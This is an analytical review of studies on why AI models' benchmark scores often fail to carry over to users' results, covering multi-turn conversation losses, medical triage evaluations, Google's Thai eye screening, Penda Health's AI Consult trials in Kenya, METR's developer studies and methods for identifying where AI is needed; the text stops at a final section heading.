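Some of the loss comes from the models. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) took benchmark tasks that models normally receive in a single message and split them across several. In one of the original problems, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%, and the model is asked for his profit. In the split version, a simulated user asks how much profit a friend made on his home, then gives the price, the repair cost and the rise in value in separate messages.

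The researchers ran more than 200,000 of these conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Performance fell by 39% on average. GPT-4.1, for instance, fell from 93.0% to 46.0% on writing database queries and from 96.6% to 72.6% on writing code. Models that received all the pieces together in one message kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces didn't cause the drop.

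Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times to separate ability from reliability. They measured ability by a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) and unreliability by the gap between its best and worst runs (the 90th percentile minus the 10th). Ability fell by only about 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. With the same instruction, a good run and a bad run were typically 50 points apart. The models tended to answer too early, assume missing details, and then build on their own wrong answers even after the user had supplied the facts. Telling a model in advance that the details would arrive gradually improved results by about 1%. Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation with everything collected in one message.

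These users were also simulated, and the Oxford trial gives good reason to distrust simulated users. But Laban and colleagues used them to study models and did not claim to reproduce human behaviour. If a model gives a worse answer when it receives the same facts in pieces, then people who give it facts that way are likely to get worse answers. How much worse is uncertain, though Laban and colleagues suspect that real conversations are harder than their simulated ones.

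Newer models still have the problem, though its severity depends heavily on the task. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), simulated users added details, changed their minds and switched to related tasks. After six such changes, GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, but only from 86% to 80% on repairing real software, a difference of three tasks out of 50. On the same software tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed only one fewer, but GPT 5.1 dropped from 72% to zero, largely because it used up its allowance of actions before finishing.

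Researchers disagree about why models do worse over several turns of conversation. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to models misreading what the user wants rather than to a lack of ability. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering and found that, for some, much of the drop came from rewording the question, before any conversation had begun. The effect is also hard to measure. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, but the judge that marked the answers didn't have all the earlier evidence, so the fall may not be due to the conversation at all.

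Training may recover much of this loss. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), extra training recovered 75–100% of it on a mathematics task, though the smallest model became somewhat worse at handling single messages. This supports the use of benchmarks, because researchers could train models against the problem once Laban and colleagues had turned it into a score.

A better model's lead can shrink when patients ask follow-up questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on medical questions from real patients, including the follow-ups they actually asked. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on first questions and 59.0 on the next ones, while the older GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 was still ahead by the third question, but its lead had shrunk by about half, from 17.0 points to 8.8.

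### When the patient's history is incomplete

The Oxford participants left out symptoms, which a good assistant would notice. Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, tested directly whether models notice missing information. They generated 1,000 conversations between a doctor and a patient with headache or facial pain, and controlled how many of 40 clinical facts each one contained. A model then read each transcript and gave a diagnosis and recommendations.

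With all 40 facts, GPT-5.2 included the correct diagnosis in 97.5% of cases. With only eight, it recommended routine follow-up or no doctor at all in 42.9% of emergencies that threatened the patient's life or sight, compared with 7.0% when the history was complete. It listed about 5.3 diagnoses either way, whereas a careful doctor tends to consider more possibilities when they know less. When Auger and Scott asked whether to order a scan or a spinal tap, GPT-5.2 could answer that there wasn't enough information to decide. It did so in 5.2% of cases with full histories and 13.8% with the sparsest ones.

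An AI model wrote the patients' lines, and the missing facts were sampled rather than chosen to match what people tend to forget. GPT-5.2 also could not ask questions. Still, it would score close to perfect on an exam made up of complete cases, and that score would not measure how it behaves with a vague patient.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. Within weeks the company reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, soon tested how well the chatbot judges urgency. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases, varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and collected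 960 answers. News reports concentrated on the finding that the chatbot recommended something less urgent than the emergency department in 52% of emergencies.

That figure comes from 33 of 64 answers, and all 64 were about either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33. In another 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot never missed the emergency. Every prompt included instructions to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if the chatbot would normally ask a question first.

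OpenAI objected that people don't use the product this way. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said the company had built it for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not to give a verdict on a single prompt.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, checked how much the format mattered. They gave the original cases to six other models and changed the form of the question and answer while keeping the medical facts the same. On the four case descriptions behind the 52% figure, they found:

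| Question and answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter required | 17% |
| Patient-style message, free answer | 50% |
| Patient-style message, one letter required | 21% |

All the free answers that counted as failures recommended seeing a doctor soon. Many were conditional, such as advice to check blood sugar now and go to the emergency department if it was high. The marking scheme reduced each such plan to a single letter. In a separate test with a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

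The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use. But OpenAI's reply doesn't show that the true rate is lower. OpenAI assumes that conversation helps, but in the Oxford trial the models did worse in conversation than when they received the full case at once. ChatGPT Health might be better than those models at drawing out missing details, and developers can design assistants to ask for them, but neither the original study nor the replication included a patient who could answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call such a test the most important missing experiment in the field and suggest scripting the patient's replies in advance.

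### Professionals with a model, and the model without them

Experts, like amateurs, struggle to make use of an accurate model. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model barely improved doctors' diagnoses. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. It covers 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did substantially better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

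A person using a model can do better than the person alone but worse than the model alone. Suppose a dermatologist catches 150 of the 200 melanomas in a set of mole photographs, Model A catches 170, and the dermatologist using Model A catches 160. The dermatologist finds ten more cancers with the model's help, but ten fewer than the model would have found alone, because the dermatologist sometimes overruled it when it was right. Whether the result is a success depends on the alternative. A hospital that won't let software decide alone should compare the 160 with the 150 the dermatologist catches unaided.

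The meta-analysis found that a person and an AI working together did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are better at the task than the system can usually tell when to ignore it, but others often can't. These pairings also did worse at making decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, than at creating something, such as a text or an image, although only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creative tasks. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved modern chatbots. If the pattern holds, a better model will tend to improve people's results but leave those results further below what the model could achieve alone.

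### METR's trials with software developers

Software development offers the best evidence of how people's results with AI change over time, because METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has studied it more than once. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who knew their projects well. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI tools for each one.

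The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models of early 2025 already scored well on coding benchmarks, so the result became a popular example of high scores that don't make users more productive. It also shows why asking users whether a tool helps can't replace measuring what they do with it.

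METR's first estimate was reasonable for its time, but AI tools improved so quickly that it was out of date within a year. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published the results in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers who returned from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, also with a range that included no effect. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because some programmers refused to join rather than do part of their work without AI, and others kept back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it.

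### When higher scores carry over

METR's trials suggest that better models can eventually improve users' results, even where earlier models slowed users down. Some of the improvement may have come from the programmers' extra practice and from changes to the software around the models. But programmers have advantages that the Oxford participants lacked. The model can read much of the information it needs in the project's files, and a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. The student with the headache had to supply every fact and had no way to test the advice.

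Higher scores should therefore help people most when the model can get the relevant facts itself and the user can either recognise a good answer or safely let the model act alone. Designers can sometimes give the model direct access to those facts. AI Consult, for example, reads clinicians' notes in Kenyan clinics without being asked. The mole classifier also has this advantage, because it works from a photograph instead of the patient's description.

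The score must also come from work that resembles the user's. Suppose a manager at a research firm has to choose between two models with the same score on an index that averages many benchmarks. If the staff tested both models on a few of last month's assignments and marked the results, they might find one clearly better at the firm's work, while another firm might find the opposite.

That would still test the models rather than people using them. To learn whether the staff do better work with the chosen model, the firm would have to pick at random which assignments they may use it on, as METR did with its programmers.

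## Why do accurate systems fail or succeed in the workplace?

A trial like METR's can show whether people work better with AI, but learning why usually requires watching them work. Researchers have closely watched and measured two medical systems. Google's eye-screening system read photographs about as well as specialists, but it sent Thai patients on needless journeys until researchers noticed and changed the referral rules. Penda Health built AI Consult for its clinics in Kenya and revised it with its clinicians. The tool reduced clinicians' errors, but a large trial found no clear benefit to patients.

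### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness if it is not caught early. Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year but had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the process could take ten weeks.

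Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy. Its developers had tested it on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's screening programme, so the photographs came from the right population. But they were all gradable, meaning clear enough to judge, and clinics also produce many unclear ones.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports what Google's researchers found when they observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics over eight months. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* puts the share of images rejected at 8% to 39%, a range that probably reflects differences between clinics.

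Engineers had set the system to reject poor images so that it wouldn't give unreliable answers. This requirement sounds sensible, and the mole-classifier team might well have chosen it too. But a patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses resented the rejections when the eyes looked healthy to them, and some wasted time retaking or editing pictures. The rejections also made more work for specialists, whose shortage was the reason for trying the system.

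Slow internet connections caused further delays because the system had to upload every image. At one clinic, where patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., staff screened only ten in the first two hours.

When the system worked, nurses could identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner. Some also hoped its results would support their readings when doctors dismissed them. "They don't believe us," one nurse told Beede and colleagues. Google could not have learned of this possible benefit by measuring accuracy alone.

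### What Google changed and what it measured

The researchers responded by changing the referral rule, which did not require a better model. Eye specialists would look at each rejected image alongside the patient's records and decide whether the patient needed to travel. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, writes that the new rule reduced unnecessary journeys, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures.

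A separate study measured the system's accuracy in use. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. They compared the system with regional retina specialists who checked every image, and used the agreed verdict of a separate specialist panel as the right answer. For disease that threatened a patient's sight, the results were:

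| | Google's system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Patients without it correctly cleared | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The accuracy study of Google's system ran from December 2018 to March 2020 and seems to be the one that Beede says took place alongside the fieldwork. The system was therefore matching specialists during roughly the same period in which it was frustrating nurses, so the dates don't support the idea that it failed, was redesigned by Google, and then succeeded. Its accuracy has also held up elsewhere. ReachMD's *Advancements in Diabetic Eye Disease Screening* (2025) reports that it found every case needing referral in a mobile service for First Nations people in the Pilbara, a remote region of Australia.

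None of these results shows that fewer people went blind. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary on the Thai study, calls benefits such as better attendance at referrals "implied but unproven". It adds that more referrals won't help if the health system has no specialist to see the patients.

Suppose 100 people have sight-threatening disease, 60% of those whom screening detects go to their appointment, and the hospital treats everyone who arrives. About 51 people would get treatment at the specialists' detection rate (100 × 0.848 × 0.6), and about 55 at the system's. If the clinic kept the specialists but raised attendance to 80%, about 68 would get treatment. An immediate result might raise attendance, since the nurse can explain it while the patient is still in the room, but a study would have to test this.

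Google has since partnered with organisations that aim to deliver 6 million AI-supported screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. It has also been working with Thailand's health ministry on implementation and cost-effectiveness, and this work could provide some of the missing evidence.

### How Penda revised AI Consult

Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. They treat conditions ranging from infants' fevers to high blood pressure. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at AI Consult after two earlier attempts to support clinical officers with software.

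Penda's first system, in 2019–2020, used fixed rules to remind clinicians of the guidelines for common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, although Penda was making other improvements at the same time. The rules covered few conditions, so in February 2024 Penda added a language model that clinicians could consult by clicking a button. An audit of 100 cases rated 85 of the model's replies 4 or 5 out of 5 and found none unsafe, but clinicians used the model in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice.

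The 2025 version runs automatically. Whenever a clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o without the patient's identity. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing but can still overrule.

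A yellow alert from an AI tool helped a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, find a heart defect in a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, she says the alert advised her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed the defect. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time.

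Getting the timing right took several attempts. Penda first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. With earlier checks, if a clinician dismissed a red alert while still typing, the click triggered a check of the unfinished notes, which could set off another red alert, and then another. Engineers had to stop those clicks from triggering checks.

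Penda also had to decide which problems should interrupt clinicians. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. But early versions also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were reasonable to point out but unrealistic to fill in a busy clinic, so Penda relaxed that rule. It stopped the model from requesting tests its clinics didn't have, or blood pressure readings for children, which they don't routinely take. Penda added the green tick after finding in testing that, without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

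Some faults appeared only in real use. When Penda's staff shadowed clinicians, they found that many simultaneous requests had slowed replies so much that the advice came too late. Engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. To avoid delays, Penda also preferred a fast model to one that reasons for longer, even though the slower kind does better on difficult medical questions.

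### The 2025 study

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

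Those are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also report that AI Consult prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100. If that is a 12.7% reduction, clinicians without the tool made treatment errors in about 57 of every 100 visits, and those with it in about 49. The same arithmetic gives diagnostic errors in roughly 35 of every 100 visits without the tool and 29 with it.

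An error rate above half is surprisingly high. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that the high starting rates and an unusual way of measuring errors may have inflated the benefit. The doctors rated what clinicians had written down, so better notes could be mistaken for better care. They also agreed only modestly with one another about which visits contained errors. Grading by two OpenAI models showed larger falls in treatment errors, of 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had already influenced the clinicians' notes.

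Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better. The difference wasn't significant, and only about 40% of patients answered. Patients' own judgements also have limits, since those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because they had got the medicine they wanted.

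The median visit was also longer with AI Consult, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. In a clinic with a queue, an extra three minutes per patient could mean fewer people get seen.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested in a trial whether patients got better when clinical officers used AI Consult. Their paper, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, was published in *Nature Medicine* in summer 2026. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

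Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The raw figures lean slightly against the tool and the adjusted ones towards it. This can happen when the two groups see patients in different places. At one clinic, the AI group had 329 patients and the other group only 24. Suppose AI Consult cuts the failure rate from 4% to 3% at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1% to 0.5% at another. If the AI group sees 800 patients at the first clinic and 200 at the second, it has 25 failures. If the other group sees 200 at the first and 800 at the second, it has 16, even though the tool helped at both clinics.

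The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. It was designed to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. If failures had fallen by about 13%, as treatment errors did in the 2025 study, there would have been 2.5 fewer per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate of five fewer, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, is compatible with both that reduction and no effect. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

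The two studies also suggest that most errors doctors find in records don't cause a detectable failure within two weeks. Many of the patients had infections, which often clear up even after mediocre treatment. Other mistakes take longer to cause harm. If Njeri had missed the baby's heart defect, a 14-day follow-up might not have recorded anything wrong.

The documented quality of care did improve again. A panel of Kenyan family doctors was more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. Using the model cost about 4 cents a patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. This comparison excludes the cost of building the software and supporting its users. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time in the 2025 study may not be inevitable.

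Clinicians still left much of the advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 replies that came with red alerts and rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 replies completely, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the panel thought their choice justified in only 284 cases. Some distrust is healthy, since 42 replies were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but clinicians rejected far more advice than that.

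The trial may also have understated AI Consult's effect. It began four days after the earlier rollout ended, in the same company, so some clinicians in the group without AI Consult may have used it that spring. In the 2025 study, the share of the AI group's visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared. If some of them applied what they had learned while in the trial's group without AI Consult, the difference between the two groups would have been smaller.

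### Model, design or coaching?

OpenAI funded the 2025 study, and several of its employees co-wrote it. In *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the company describes a "model-implementation gap" between what models can do and how people use them, and states that model performance is no longer the limiting factor. It attributes AI Consult's success to a capable model, a design that fitted clinicians' work, and Penda's efforts to get them to use it. OpenAI sells models, so it has an interest in saying that the remaining problem lies elsewhere, but the button version supports its view because clinicians neglected advice that auditors rated highly.

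The 2025 study can't show how much each of the three contributed, because clinicians in the AI group got all of them and their colleagues got none. The closest available test is to compare two periods. In the first month, clinicians had initial training but no continuing support. From March, respected colleagues explained the tool's strengths and limits, Penda coached clinicians who weren't acting on alerts, and each clinician saw how they ranked against their peers.

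Penda tracked how many visits ended with an unresolved red alert. It could do this for both groups because the software also ran silently for clinicians without access.

| | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left with a red alert, AI group | 35–40% | fell to 20% |
| Visits left with a red alert, other group | 35–40% | about 40% |
| Reduction in history-taking errors | 16.7% | 31.8% |
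| Reduction in errors in ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The model was the same throughout, so a better model can't explain the change. The early figures also suggest that a good interface isn't enough. AI Consult already appeared automatically in the first month, yet clinicians who could see the red alerts resolved hardly more of the problems than those who couldn't.

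But Penda also spent the first month repairing the software, and clinicians were getting used to it, so coaching wasn't the only change. One early fault was that red alerts weren't reliably visible. An infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician ever saw them.

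The larger effect later on could also be due to chance. Korom and colleagues call it "significantly greater", but the margins of error overlap. By a rough calculation from those margins, if the true effect had been constant, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time for treatment errors and about 18% for diagnostic errors. The fall in unresolved alerts is much clearer. Because Penda was ranking clinicians on the alert, some may have learned to write notes that turned it off. But this wouldn't easily explain why doctors who never saw the alerts also found fewer errors.

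Penda could give some clinicians the old button and others the automatic alerts, using the same model for both, and coach a random half of each group. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of the design from that of the coaching, and show whether coaching works only when the advice arrives at the right moment.

In both countries, engineers had built the underlying model before anyone studied how these clinics would use it. Google's researchers then found that a referral rule was causing needless journeys, and Penda's found that its alerts came too late. Both teams could fix the problem without training a new model. This is good evidence for watching users before a system spreads widely, but weaker evidence for studying them before building the model, because Penda's earlier fixed rules suited its clinics but covered few conditions, and only a more capable model could fill that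 gap.

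## How can anyone find out where AI is needed?

Google and Penda each began with a shortage of medical expertise that people in the clinics could have described without any research. Much AI research begins instead with a dataset that someone else collected. Some critics think this does more damage than any flaw in the models, because even a model that works well does little good if it solves the wrong problem.

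### Choosing the problem first

In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) checked 152 papers from the previous year's ICML, one of the conferences where Birhane and colleagues later looked for mentions of social need. Of the 148 papers with experiments, 34 used only artificial data or standard datasets from an online archive. Only one of the 148 included an explanation of what its results meant for the field that the data came from.

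The archive's most popular datasets included ones on irises and mushrooms, and Wagstaff asked whether botanists or mycologists needed a program to classify them. A botanist might be satisfied with 80% accuracy, while someone about to eat the mushroom might want 99%. In that case, raising accuracy from 85% to 90% would help neither of them.

Wagstaff argues that researchers should start by asking how many people a solution would affect, and how well it would have to work to improve on what those people do now. A solution can help without performing as well as possible, just as a neighbour who runs to fetch a doctor for a sick child doesn't need to be an Olympic runner, as long as the doctor arrives in time. Wagstaff also set the field six challenges, such as saving $100 million through better decisions and halving cybersecurity break-ins. These are poor guides to daily work because results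 of that size take years and depend on many people, so a researcher couldn't tell which change to a model had helped.

In *Position*, a call for "responsible, application-driven" research, Hartman, Ong and colleagues (2025) explain how experts come to choose badly. Professionals learn to define a problem in terms that their own methods can handle, leaving out the history and politics that don't fit. For example, data on food production are scarce worldwide for social as well as technical reasons, so AI alone won't fix the shortage. Hartman and colleagues want each project to begin with a team that includes people from outside universities. The team would agree on measures of success for that particular use and then test the system in stages. In *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024) argue that the field's reviewing, hiring and teaching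 hold application-driven work back.

This is a reasonable argument, but Hartman and colleagues don't compare projects that chose their problems this way with projects that didn't.

### Systems that don't do their job

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that people who debate the ethics of AI often fail to ask first whether the system works. They took a database of AI controversies compiled by journalists and others, picked out 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted them by cause.

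One of their examples began in 2014, when the BBC revealed that some foreign students in Britain were paying others to sit their English exams. The testing company used voice recognition to find the cheats. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, leaving only 3% above suspicion. The Home Office began cancelling visas without asking an expert whether the evidence was reliable. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If that means the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, the system wrongly invalidated between about 340 and 10,000 tests.

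The cheating was real, so the Home Office had chosen a genuine problem, but it still harmed innocent people. Many of the other cases are similar. Raji and colleagues divide the failures into impossible tasks, bad engineering, trouble after release, and false or exaggerated claims, and only the impossible tasks come purely from choosing the wrong problem. The collection contains only failures, so it can't show what proportion of AI systems fail.

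General-purpose models make the question harder to answer. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that representative tests of such models are difficult to design and that some faults appear only in real use.

### Four ways to look for a need

Watching people work is the slowest method, but it can reveal problems that nobody thinks to mention. Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues spent four years following AI projects alongside software developers at a multinational fashion company. According to Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail*, they traced the projects' shortcomings to the earliest contact between the developers and other employees. A study like this gives a detailed picture of one company.

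Interviews are a quicker way to find out. AI researchers had built systems to predict which intensive-care patients would need a ventilator or develop sepsis. But when other researchers interviewed intensive-care doctors and nurses, the staff mostly wanted help keeping track of how patients were progressing and whom to see first. *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples* (2024), which describes these interviews, reports that they wanted this mainly to lighten their mental load, and less to help them make decisions.

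A task inventory lists everything that people in an occupation do. The US Department of Labor maintains one called O*NET, with entries such as "Analyze credit data and financial statements" for credit analysts. Researchers can ask workers about each entry. This method covers far more jobs than anyone could observe but reveals much less about each one.

Workshops bring together people who know the work and people who know what AI can do. Researchers who favour them say that data scientists working alone come up with products nobody wants, and that doctors or designers working alone suggest ones that can't be built.

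### Uses that tolerate mistakes

Teams also overlook easy uses of AI, according to Yildirim, Oh and colleagues (2023) in *Creating Design Resources to Scaffold the Ideation of AI Concepts*. The researchers collected 40 common AI features from 14 fields, including spam filters, step counters and tumour detection, and judged how accurate each had to be before people would find it useful. For 25 of the 40, they judged "moderate" performance, defined as below about 90% accuracy, to be enough. For example, a voicemail transcript with a wrong word in every sentence is still more useful than no transcript.

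Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a right answer brings a benefit *b*, a wrong one does harm *c*, and the system is right with probability *p*. On average it helps if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

p > c / (b + c)

A program that suggests the order in which doctors should visit their patients can be useful even if it is often wrong, because the doctors will see everyone anyway. A bad order might do only a quarter as much harm as a good one does good, in which case the program would be worth having if it was right more than 20% of the time. If a wrong dose of sedative does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good, a program that sets the dose has to be right more than 98% of the time. A mole classifier that is too inaccurate to make a diagnosis could still be used to put the most suspicious photographs at the top of a dermatologist's pile, provided the dermatologist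 looks at all of them.

Many companies already offered each of the 40 features. Easy uses may be common among them because demanding ones tended to fail, which would support the advice to start with something easy. But without a comparable list of failed products, nobody can say how much safer the easy uses are.

Yildirim and colleagues also found that starting from users' needs could make ideas worse. They gave ten design students descriptions of typical customers and their frustrations, and asked them for AI features for a taxi app and a holiday-rental service. Almost none of the ideas were easy to build, even after the students had seen slides on what AI can do. The customer research seemed to encourage students to treat AI as magic. Several wanted to predict which customers would cancel, for example, because cancellations were on the list of frustrations, although past behaviour is a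 poor guide to who will cancel.

The researchers then held two workshops on intensive care with doctors, nurses and data scientists. The first started from needs, with questions such as how to reduce paperwork. Most of the ideas were hard to build, and only about half seemed useful. One idea was to forecast when a nurse and a doctor would disagree about a patient, but this would help only if the forecast was right about nine times out of ten.

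The second workshop began with everyday examples of what AI does moderately well. A spam filter sorts messages into two groups, so the facilitators asked what clinicians might want to sort. One nurse suggested separating "sick" patients from "busy" ones, since a patient with many weeping wounds takes up a lot of nursing time but may not be the most ill. Other participants suggested ordering medicines from the pharmacy before anyone asked for them. The team judged many of these ideas useful and fairly easy to build.

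The comparison was biased towards the second workshop because the team had already practised, the facilitators pushed back on ideas that needed near-perfect accuracy, and the researchers rated ideas that they had helped to produce. Most of the new ideas also needed data that the team didn't have, despite its records from 39 intensive-care units. The team eventually sketched a tool to identify patients who might be ready to come off a ventilator. Eleven other clinicians liked the sketch, but their approval doesn't show that patients would do better.

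Still, the workshops are evidence against a strict rule that teams should study users before they consider the technology, because the better ideas came when people thought about both at once. Keeping the list of examples current is hard, since investors' enthusiasm makes it difficult to tell which products really succeed. *Exploring the Innovation Opportunities for Pre-trained Models* (2025) therefore drew its examples from 85 research projects, a substitute that its authors call "better than nothing".

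### What 1,500 workers wanted

The largest attempt to map needs across many occupations is a survey of American workers. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, used O*NET to pick tasks that people do on a computer at least once a month. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated 844 of these tasks. They first talked aloud about their jobs and thought about whether they enjoyed each task and feared losing work. Then they said, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much they would want an AI system to do it for them completely. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well existing systems could do each task. The two ratings divide the tasks into four zones:

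| | AI can do it well | AI can't yet do it well |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want it automated | "Green light": use AI | "R&D opportunity": do more research |
| Workers don't want it automated | "Red light": be careful | "Low priority" |

Workers on balance favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks (those with an average rating above 3), most often because it would free them for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the figure was only 17.1%. Workers' desire for automation correlated only weakly (0.17) with what experts thought possible.

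Shao and colleagues examined where investment went by using a language model to match the tasks to companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor. They report that 41.0% of the matches fell in the "red light" and "low priority" zones, and call this a critical mismatch. But the average number of companies per task didn't differ significantly between the zones, so start-ups seem to have ignored workers' wishes more than opposed them. There is stronger evidence that start-ups crowded into a few kinds of work, since the five occupations with the most matches were all in computing or business analysis. Counting companies also gives a two-person start-up the same weight as a very large company.

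The ratings of individual tasks are rough. The researchers collected 7,016 ratings before they removed occupations with too few workers, so each task had, on average, at most about eight. If workers' scores for a task typically vary by 1.2 points, the average of eight scores has a standard error of about 0.4. Many tasks scored between 2 and 4, and a few different respondents could have moved those near 3 into another zone. The experts' ratings also date from early 2025, and AI can now do many things it couldn't do then.

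### Why AI projects fail, and how many do

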